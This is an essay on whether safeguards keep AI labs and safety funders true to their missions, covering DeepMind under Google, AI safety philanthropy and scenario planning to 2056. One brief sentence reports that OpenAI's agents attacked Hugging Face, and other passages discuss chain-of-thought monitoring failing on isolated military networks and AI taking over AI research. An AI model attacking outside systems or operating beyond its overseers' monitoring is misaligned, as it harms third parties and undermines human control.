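DeepMind was in a strong bargaining position when Google sought to buy it. It had enough cash to stay independent and planned to pay for research by designing games, according to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019). Facebook was also bidding (Efrati, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*). The founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis.

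The board's powers came from a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. An anonymous source told Hodson that senior barristers drafted it and that both companies signed it in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind built. A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement.

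Nobody has published the text, so outsiders can't tell who could enforce it, who appointed the board or who would decide whether a system counted as AGI. If Google made that last decision, it could delay the board's involvement indefinitely by not classifying any system as AGI.

There is little sign that the board did much. The New York Times reported in 2023 that DeepMind's ethics board had met only once, in 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It isn't clear whether this was the same body that Hodson described in 2019.

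The military ban is also known only secondhand. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, calls it an explicit promise that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, resigned over a Pentagon contract, so he is not a neutral witness. But he quotes an interview in which a journalist described the ban to Hassabis as part of a signed contract, and Hassabis did not dispute it.

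### DeepMind Health

DeepMind started a health division in 2016 to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the work required patient records, Suleyman set up a panel of outside reviewers. The University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a first-hand account of the panel, presents it as an ambitious attempt to go beyond what the law required. But Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, quit in 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, replied that members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality.

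In November 2018, Google announced that its new health division would absorb DeepMind's. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that combining the teams would bring more resources, and that no hospital's contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

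The panel could criticize the takeover but could not stop it. The hospitals were better protected because each had a contract it could refuse to transfer.

### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal status. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson that the founders had suggested a non-profit legal structure. They argued that a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Olson's later book, *Supremacy* (2024), describes a plan for a "global interest company" that would serve the world instead of shareholders. Turner, citing Mallaby's account, describes a spin-out under a semi-independent board.

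These designs would have taken different amounts of power from Google. A non-profit has no shareholders, so Google would have become a funder or a customer. With a semi-independent board, Google could have kept its investment and some votes, while outside directors gained a say in how the lab used its most powerful systems.

Google refused, reasoning that it had put too much money into DeepMind for non-profit status to make sense, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. In 2017, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and still lost £282 million. By 2019, its annual loss was £477 million, or about $660 million. That is five times what OpenAI's charity took in from 2016 to 2019 combined, so a non-profit DeepMind would have found it very hard to replace Google's money with donations.

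The founders had also lost most of their bargaining power. In 2013 they could have turned Google down or sold to Facebook. By 2021 Google owned the company. Their main leverage was that many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have left with him, but he stayed.

Olson reported that a Google committee, the Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Its members were mostly senior Google executives. She did not mention what had become of the original ethics board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had discussed various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

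### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime", according to *Book review*. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that pooling the two labs' talent and computing power would speed up progress.

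The merger worked commercially. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) credits Hassabis with moving researchers onto shared code and defined goals, which helped Google's Gemini models overtake OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese summary of a profile of DeepMind's best-known ethicist, says the room for pure research shrank sharply and Google's future now depended on the lab. It adds that Hassabis has acknowledged the fierce competition was a departure from his original plan to weigh each step more carefully.

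The merger gave Hassabis more influence over Google's AI than he had ever had, but it also made DeepMind's independence much less likely. Before 2023, Google could easily leave DeepMind alone because its main products didn't depend on the lab. Afterwards, a decision to delay a model for safety reasons could hold back the whole company.

### Dropping the pledge on weapons

Google made a separate set of promises in 2018. After employees protested against a military contract, it dropped the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list, which Turner quotes, ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. The principles led Google to abandon a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. DeepMind and its three founders also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which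 select and attack targets without human intervention.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In a later interview, he said that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

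The 2018 principles weighed benefits against risks, but they also listed things Google would not do regardless of how that weighing came out. An outsider could therefore check the list, unlike the rest of the principles. Turner objects that deciding each case on its merits is not a principle at all.

Hassabis's reasons support some of the change. If democracies face more serious threats, a company might reasonably help them with cyber defense or intelligence analysis. But the signers of the 2018 pledge opposed autonomous weapons because they believed that nobody should delegate a decision to kill to a machine, and that such weapons would destabilize every country. A more dangerous world doesn't refute either reason and arguably strengthens the second. Google could have narrowed the list but kept the ban on autonomous weapons. So working more closely with governments may be a legitimate revision,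 but dropping that ban looks like drift.

The practical effect became clearer in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust safety filters at the government's request. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Managers told staff that offering commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

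Google had reason to fear refusing, since the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on similar limits. Huxiu says the deal broke the 2014 military ban. It probably did violate the spirit of the ban, but outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was still in force without seeing the contract.

Google has declined some military work. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg saw records that mention an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources. Google could reject that project on ethical grounds because its purpose was obvious. But under a contract that allows any lawful use, Google may never learn what a customer does with the model.

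### What has survived

Google DeepMind still does safety and ethics research, and some of it affects products. According to Huxiu, Iason Gabriel's work on flattery by chatbots influenced how Google trains Gemini. The lab also launched the DeepMind Institute, whose website lists an essay arguing for reasoning transparency. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), also listed there, is about governing large groups of AI agents.

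The lab publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it intends to handle severe risks from its most capable models. One method it discusses is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Turner points out that Google's staff can't do this when a model runs on an isolated military network, and he doubts that the military has people trained to do it instead. He is guessing about the technical arrangements, but if he is right, the framework offers the least protection on these networks, where mistakes could be most dangerous.

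Google also controls when and how it reports on safety. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that a governance expert called the report "meager". That December, Fortune (2025) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute tests the lab's models only under a voluntary agreement. The institute had also just become the lab's research partner, which raised doubts about its objectivity. William Isaac, the lab's director of responsibility, responded that the partnership was separate from the testing and concerned future questions rather than current models.

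DeepMind's leadership was unusually stable. Hassabis ran the lab for almost 16 years, more than 12 of them under Google, and Legg is still its chief AGI scientist. No safeguard at Google DeepMind has lasted longer than their tenures, and Hassabis came to think that people were the better safeguard.

### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had first wanted an arrangement that would keep AI safe without anyone having to trust Google. He later decided this was unrealistic. He expected that even a safety oversight board would fail "when it came to the crunch", and that rules written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He therefore worked to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be included when a safety question came up.

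Good evidence supports parts of this view. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023 but could not keep him out. The deeds of Islamic waqfs became outdated, much as Hassabis expects safety rules to. An insider also hears about problems early and can change a model before anyone outside knows it exists.

Turner replies that a person with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board, but also owns shares in the company, has friends among colleagues and has no duty to explain decisions. He notes that Hassabis reached this view only after Pichai had refused him a more independent structure. If a seat at the table was worth so much, he would also expect the Pentagon contract to contain at least one binding limit.

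Turner's last argument is strong but not conclusive, since he couldn't know what Hassabis said in private or what the terms would have been without him. But the secrecy is also a problem for Hassabis, because nobody outside Google can rely on his influence if they can't tell whether it works.

Personal influence also depends on keeping the job. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and doesn't have the title of chief executive. Hassabis still has access to Google's leaders, but he no longer runs the work he wanted to influence. The trust a leader builds over years doesn't pass to a successor.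 Suleyman, the ethics board's strongest advocate, had already left Google in 2022.

Turner's own proposal had a similar weakness. He drafted a plan for a seven-member body to review military contracts, appointed by Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Managers could have overridden the body's advice, but a yearly report to AI staff would have listed each time they did. Hassabis passed the plan to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received their assessment. Dean then left Google in August to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company left more room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. If Google had adopted Turner's plan, Dean's successor could have appointed more compliant members.

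### An owner's promise and an outsider's right

The 2014 agreement was a contract, and a contract protects a mission only if someone independent can enforce it. If DeepMind held the rights as a company, Google controlled both sides once it owned all the shares, and could have the contract cancelled. If the founders held the rights personally, they would have had to sue their employer to enforce them. The AI principles were weaker still, because Google could rewrite them without asking anyone.

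The hospitals' right to consent was different because Google could not exercise it for them. California's attorney general had a similar right over OpenAI's charitable assets and used it to win concessions. Anthropic's trust holds its power through a special share.

In 2014, when they had another bidder, DeepMind's founders could have asked for a sale contract that let an outside charity withdraw Google's license to DeepMind's technology if Google used it for weapons. Google might have offered less money or walked away. If it had agreed, it would have had to convince the charity in 2025 that the world had changed enough to justify lifting the ban, and Hassabis could have made his case to people who didn't work for Google. The license would also have had to cover whatever the lab built later, because a ban limited to the software of 2014 would have been useless by 2025, when the military wanted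 Gemini, a product of both labs.

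## Safety funders and research non-profits

A safety non-profit has no shareholders and no model to sell, so it escapes most of the pressure that changed OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it still depends on donors, and sometimes on a host institution that employs its staff. Its work can end if a donor goes bankrupt, its host withdraws support, or its best researchers decide to do something else.

### Coefficient Giving and its main donors

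Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy (GiveWell 2017). According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Coefficient's staff find and assess grants, but most of the money belongs to the couple, who can decline to spend it.

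In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including research on whether digital minds could suffer and parts of the online community where concern about AI first spread. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants took up the couple's attention and hurt their reputation, as well as costing money. Some organizations lost their main funder even though their work hadn't changed. One of them was run by Oliver Habryka, who announced a fund called Lightcone Commons in 2026, with Moskovitz among its first backers. A donor who leaves may therefore come back, but a small non-profit may not survive until then.

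Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on 18 November 2025 and opened its program areas to other donors as shared funds, but said its mission was the same. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that it had directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount, but roughly four-fifths of the total still came from the couple behind Good Ventures. The new donors have so far done little to diversify AI safety funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health.

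Coefficient's AI grants show no sign of drift. Its spending on technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But Berger warned that working with more donors would tempt the organization to be more cautious, and that it must still make bets that look strange. AI safety was one of those bets in 2015, and a funder that had to please twenty donors might not have made it.

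The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
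| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | At least $50 million |

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and is forecast to supply about 56% in 2026. These shares are rough because some money appears in two rows and many of the figures are guesses. Berger wrote in March that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. If it stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, Coefficient's share would fall to about a third.

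### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on AI risk, pandemics and other long-term dangers. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and had committed about $160 million by September. But it had no endowment and relied on Bankman-Fried's wealth. On 10 November, its whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

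The fund's staff were still supporting the causes they had promised to support when the money disappeared, so the fund's mission ended without having drifted. Some recipients never got the grants they had planned around, and others had to give money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. Open Philanthropy couldn't simply fill the gap. That month, it paused most new funding commitments for work on long-term risks while it reconsidered how much it could fund.

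### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It was one of the first academic groups to study the dangers of advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy awarded it about £13 million in 2018. Despite this grant, the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

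Bostrom blamed bureaucracy. Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher at the institute, wrote in its final report that it had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty. In January 2023, Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, which the university condemned. The hiring freeze was already more than two years old by then, so the email can't explain why the conflict started, but it may have made the faculty less willing to rescue the institute.

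The university could close the institute without having to show that its work was bad. The institute was not a separate legal entity, so its donors could not keep it open by offering more money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, avoided the closure because it had become an independent non-profit in 2021.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed direction twice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of AI smarter than people. Within a few years, Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would be dangerous by default, and MIRI spent most of the next two decades on the mathematics of making one safe.

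In late 2020, MIRI said that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, it put public communication and policy ahead of research, and the team working on its older mathematical questions left that year. MIRI now argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made that case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

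This was probably a legitimate revision. MIRI did the research to prevent a catastrophe, but the research had failed by MIRI's own account, and AI capabilities were advancing much faster than methods of control. MIRI also announced the failure before it had a new program to promote, which an organization looking for an excuse would have been less likely to do.

The argument for calling MIRI's change drift is that many safety researchers concluded only that one approach had failed, and moved to others, such as experiments on existing models. MIRI's conclusion that no technical approach will be ready in time rests heavily on the judgment of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also decides what would count as evidence against it. MIRI could answer this criticism by stating which research results would persuade it to stop calling for a halt. The change also isn't evidence of whether MIRI would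 keep its purpose under new leaders, because Yudkowsky is still there.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, tracks trends in AI and tests what models can do. Open Philanthropy provided much of its early funding. In April 2025, three people from Epoch, including its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can practice office tasks. Mechanize's stated goal is to automate all work. Some people in the AI safety field complained that donations meant to reduce risk had helped prepare a company that would speed up AI development.

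The three founders believed that automation would make people far richer, and they had argued publicly that fears of AI were exaggerated. They acted on these beliefs without being bribed and without anyone taking over a board. Epoch carried on, and its stated purpose was to help people understand where AI is heading. Someone can pursue that purpose and also welcome where AI is heading, so it is hard to say that Epoch drifted. The donors' purpose suffered more than Epoch's, because the donors had assumed that people who measure AI progress carefully would also want to slow it down.

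An earlier episode is better evidence of a funder's influence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch revealed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its new model's score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch's contract had prevented it from telling them earlier, and Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have insisted on the right to do so. OpenAI gained an advantage over other labs and kept the arrangement quiet without having to change Epoch's mission statement.

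### Money from AI companies

The field's donors have been tied to Anthropic from the beginning. The company's first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million from investors including Moskovitz, the non-profit now called Macroscopic, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went to creditors.

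Anthropic's staff are a second source of funding. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, Axios, 2026) reports that the company matched early employees' donations three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares brought charities $4 million in shares. Roughly half of its employees take part in donation matching. The founders have promised 80% of their combined holdings, and that 80% was worth about $118 billion at the share price on the day of the listing. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that many founders and employees have ties to effective altruism, which favors AI safety and global health.

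The third source is a fund that the company controls. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so 5% was worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the value rose to $2.25 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, or about $158 billion.

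The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, but its purposes are otherwise broad. Anthropic's main example is helping workers who lose out to AI, while safety research stays inside the company. The fund is a wholly owned company rather than a charity, which makes it flexible but also leaves Anthropic in full control of the money. Safety non-profits that took its grants would face the same conflict of interest as those funded by the OpenAI Foundation.

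*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. OpenAI has not yet listed. If 5% of that money went to AI safety, it would come to $2 billion a year, nearly four times what all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

### Does the money affect funders' judgment?

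Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares can give away less if regulators delay the company's models, even if they plan to keep nothing for themselves. Anthropic's founders, for example, could sincerely regard a critical report that lowered the share price as a loss to the world's poor.

Personal ties add to the problem. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat, filled by its head, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario, then at OpenAI, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also left for Anthropic that year to help design the character of its Claude models, a move he described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Grantmakers who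 may want to work at a lab have a reason to stay on good terms with it, although these moves don't show that anyone made a biased grant. Berger wrote that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at a lab.

The best evidence on the other side is that some investors fund work against their own financial interests. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, most of which would lower the value of his Anthropic shares. Coefficient also supports Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Stan says Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. This seems more accurate as a forecast than as a description of 2026, since much of Moskovitz's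 wealth comes from Facebook and the software company Asana.

Nobody has compared the grants made by funders who hold AI shares with those made by funders who don't. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because a funder with Anthropic shares that rejects a campaign to stop frontier AI may be protecting its investment or may think the campaign will fail. Funders could make any bias easier to detect by publishing the applications they reject, with reasons, when the applicant's work threatens a company whose shares they own.

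### One funder or three

Suppose a non-profit has one funder, who has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. Now suppose it has three, who each pay a third of the budget and have the same 5% chance of leaving. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three leave in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

The three funders' risks may also be linked. In the last two rows of the table, each funder still has a 5% risk of leaving each year, but this now includes a 2% chance that a shared event, such as a crash in AI shares, makes all three leave at once. The rest of each funder's risk comes from its own separate reasons for leaving.

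| Chance of losing every funder within | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| Three independent funders, no replacements | 6% | 26% | 48% |
| Three independent funders, each replaced within a year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Three linked funders, no replacements | 20% | 40% | 58% |
| Three linked funders, each replaced within a year | 18% | 33% | 45% |

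Having three funders helps much more if the non-profit can replace one that leaves while the other two keep it going. But a small risk shared by all three removes most of this benefit. Even with replacements, it raises the 30-year risk from 0.4% to 45%, although each funder is as reliable as before. A non-profit should therefore check where its donors' money comes from before considering how many donors it has.

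A 2% shared risk may be too low. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked several people how likely the leading labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person cited an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. A 10% risk over two years is about 5% a year, though such a crash wouldn't necessarily make every donor stop giving.

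Another of Chen's respondents suggested that the loss might not matter much, because safety funding is worth less if AI has stalled. This is reasonable if disappointing technology causes the crash. It doesn't apply to one of Chen's own examples, in which Anthropic collapses because a government shuts it down in favor of a less careful rival, since the danger would remain after the money to reduce it had disappeared.

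The table covers only the loss of funding. Having several donors can also protect a mission while the money keeps coming. With three equal donors, a director who refuses an unwelcome request from one of them risks a third of the budget instead of all of it. However, the donors can press the organization to pursue different goals, and each will want its own reports.

### Other remedies

A non-profit can cap the share of its budget that comes from any one source. Coefficient and Good Ventures pay no more than 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses between them. The whole AI safety field couldn't adopt this rule yet. The other funders in the first table gave about $155 million in 2025. If every grantee had relied only on the funders in that table and kept to the 20% cap, Coefficient could have given them at most $39 million, and about $360 million would have gone unspent. The cap makes more sense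 for the few groups that inspect labs or judge other grantees, since their independence matters most.

Coefficient Giving is also creating organizations that will depend on it at first. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. In his letter, Berger warned against funders who treat grantees almost like subcontractors. A start-up grant could reduce that risk by setting a date, perhaps four years away, by which half the organization's budget must come from other sources.

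Multi-year grants give a non-profit time to replace a funder that leaves, though they don't make the funder less likely to leave. If a funder promises three years of money and renews the promise every year, the non-profit always has at least two years' warning. The Future Fund's collapse shows that donors can lose the money they have promised, so it is safer to receive the cash in advance. MIRI had this protection when it changed direction. In 2021, an anonymous donor gave it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, of which it could spend at most $2.5 million a year until 2024.

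An endowment protects a non-profit for longer than a cash reserve but requires much more money. A non-profit that spends $5 million a year would need an endowment of about $125 million to cover its spending by withdrawing 4% a year, but only $10 million for a two-year reserve. Locking up the larger sum is hard to justify for a group that expects the most dangerous period to come within ten years. An endowment should also not be invested in AI shares, because a fall in their price would shrink it at the same time as the donors' wealth.

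Spend-down commitments protect donors' intentions, but they also mean that grantees will eventually lose the funding. Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. They are in their early forties, so the money could last 40 years, or much less if they speed up their giving, which Berger says they are eager to do. They could help grantees by publishing a rough schedule and announcing any exit from a field several years ahead.

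Conflict-of-interest rules can at least remove the financial part of a bias. A funder could sell its AI shares or have an independent manager sell them gradually. Coefficient has instead committed future shares from some of its investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient's AI safety program then has less to gain if the companies do well, although Coefficient also wants the foundation to have more money for mosquito nets.

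Limits on staff moving to labs are the hardest of these remedies to enforce. California, where many of the labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Strict limits would also discourage applicants and keep careful people out of companies that need them. A funder could instead require staff to disclose job talks with a lab immediately and withdraw from decisions on any grant that affects it. No such rule would have prevented the founding of Mechanize, because its founders weren't joining a lab they had been paid to judge. They wanted a different future than their donors did, and the donors might have learned this earlier by asking.

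## Testing the safeguards against different futures

The value of each safeguard depends on what happens over the next 30 years, which nobody knows. A special share can stop a hostile bidder but not a government order, and an endowment can outlast a market crash only if most of its money is invested elsewhere. Scenario planning is a way to make decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Planners describe several possible futures and check how each plan would do in all of them, instead of picking the plan that suits the most likely one.

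### How the method works

The planners start by choosing a decision. Here, the founders of a new AI lab must decide in early 2027 which safeguards to pay for so that the lab keeps its mission until about 2056. The planners then list the forces that could affect the outcome, such as how fast AI improves, how much AI research is automated, how strong the competition is, what governments do, and how much money investors provide. Some forces are nearly certain, so they belong in every scenario. For example, most of today's founders will have retired by 2056.

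Next, the planners pick the uncertain forces that matter most and combine them into a few consistent stories. For example, labs can't double their spending every year in a story where investors abandon AI, unless someone else pays. The planners test every safeguard in every story and name early signs that would show which story is coming true. *Scenario-Based Strategic Planning* counts six steps across the main planning methods and notes that no single method includes all six.

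### Shell and the oil crisis

The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military used early forms of scenario planning in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes two planning projects that Shell started in 1965. One was a computer system for planning cash flow six years ahead. It got a lot wrong, and Shell shut it down in the early 1970s. For the other, Shell gave an employee called Ted Newland a cubicle and told him to think about the future.

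According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Newland's group drew on the Hudson Institute, founded by the former RAND analyst Herman Kahn. Kahn's American followers gave their scenarios probabilities, while Newland and his colleague Pierre Wack asked only that a scenario be plausible. Wack (1985) argued that uncertainty was a basic feature of business, so managers should accept it and make it part of their reasoning.

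In 1971 and 1972, Shell's scenario team described a world in which oil-producing countries gained power over the market and cut production. The embargo of late 1973 earned the planners their reputation, but they issued eight scenarios in 1973 alone, so it is less surprising that some resembled what happened. Shell's top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and the company came close to ending the project at least three times. Wilkinson and Kupers, who wrote a history of the project, are a former Shell planner and a former Shell executive. Their history can't show how the company would have done without scenarios.

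### Does it improve decisions?

*Does scenario planning affect performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) found that companies using scenarios grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. But this may be because stronger companies are more likely to use scenarios, as *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out.

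Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops in which transport experts assessed real American investments, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. The experts gave their opinions before seeing any scenario and again after comparing three or four. In the first two workshops, more than half of the judgments changed, but average confidence stayed almost the same. In the third, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with other experts might have had a similar effect without any scenarios.

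The experts also gave opinions on the investments after working through only one scenario. When they changed their minds about an investment that looked wasteful in that scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavorable, compared with 53% for all investments. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts had learned nothing about how likely theirs was. AI founders who plan around a single vivid story could make the same mistake.

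Other evidence for scenario planning is weaker. A quasi-experiment, *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, found no significant change in how participants rated their organizations' agility. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 ways to build scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most of the literature says the method works but rarely gives good evidence.

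Organizations can also go through the exercise without learning from it. Chermack and colleagues, who favor the method, describe a study of 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated climate scenarios as "box-ticking". They also report that leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios in 2006, partly because many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. Some of the rejected ideas did influence the center later, and SpaceX has carried NASA astronauts since 2020. The European Environment Agency, which reviewed 52 studies, warns that even well-made scenarios can fail if they are poorly embedded in the organization.

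The evidence suggests that scenarios can make people more willing to keep their options open, but not that their decisions turn out better. Scenarios are still useful for finding safeguards that depend on a single view of the future.

### Four futures to 2056

In the first future, AI does most AI research by 2029, and the leading labs produce a new generation of models every few weeks. In the second, progress is slower and several companies compete for decades. In the third, a government takes charge of what the frontier labs build. In the fourth, AI revenue disappoints in 2028, investors leave, and progress stalls until the 2040s.

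The verdicts below are judgments based on the cases in earlier sections, not measurements. "Holds" means a well-designed version of the safeguard would probably keep protecting the mission. "Partly" means it would help only for a while or with special preparation.

| Safeguard | AI takes over AI research | Decades of competition | State direction | Investment collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special shares | Partly | Holds | Fails | Fails |
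| Trusts | Partly | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| Endowments | Partly | Holds | Partly | Holds |
| Staff selection | Fails | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outside inspection | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| Public law | Partly | Holds | Partly | Holds |

Phadnis and colleagues call an investment robust if it is useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none. Endowments and public law come closest to meeting this test, because they are the only safeguards here that fail in none of the four futures. A founder can set up an endowment alone but can only campaign for a law. The other safeguards are worth having if they are cheap or if the future they suit looks likely.

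Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They could help estimate how likely each future is. But every verdict in the table is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first, and Alexander lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### If AI takes over AI research

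Selecting careful staff stops working as a safeguard in this future because the lab no longer needs most of its staff. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could reverse the board's decision by threatening to leave because the company needed them. If 20 managers and thousands of copies of an AI system can do the research, 2,000 careful researchers have little influence over it. What the lab has trained its AI systems to do then matters more than whom it hired.

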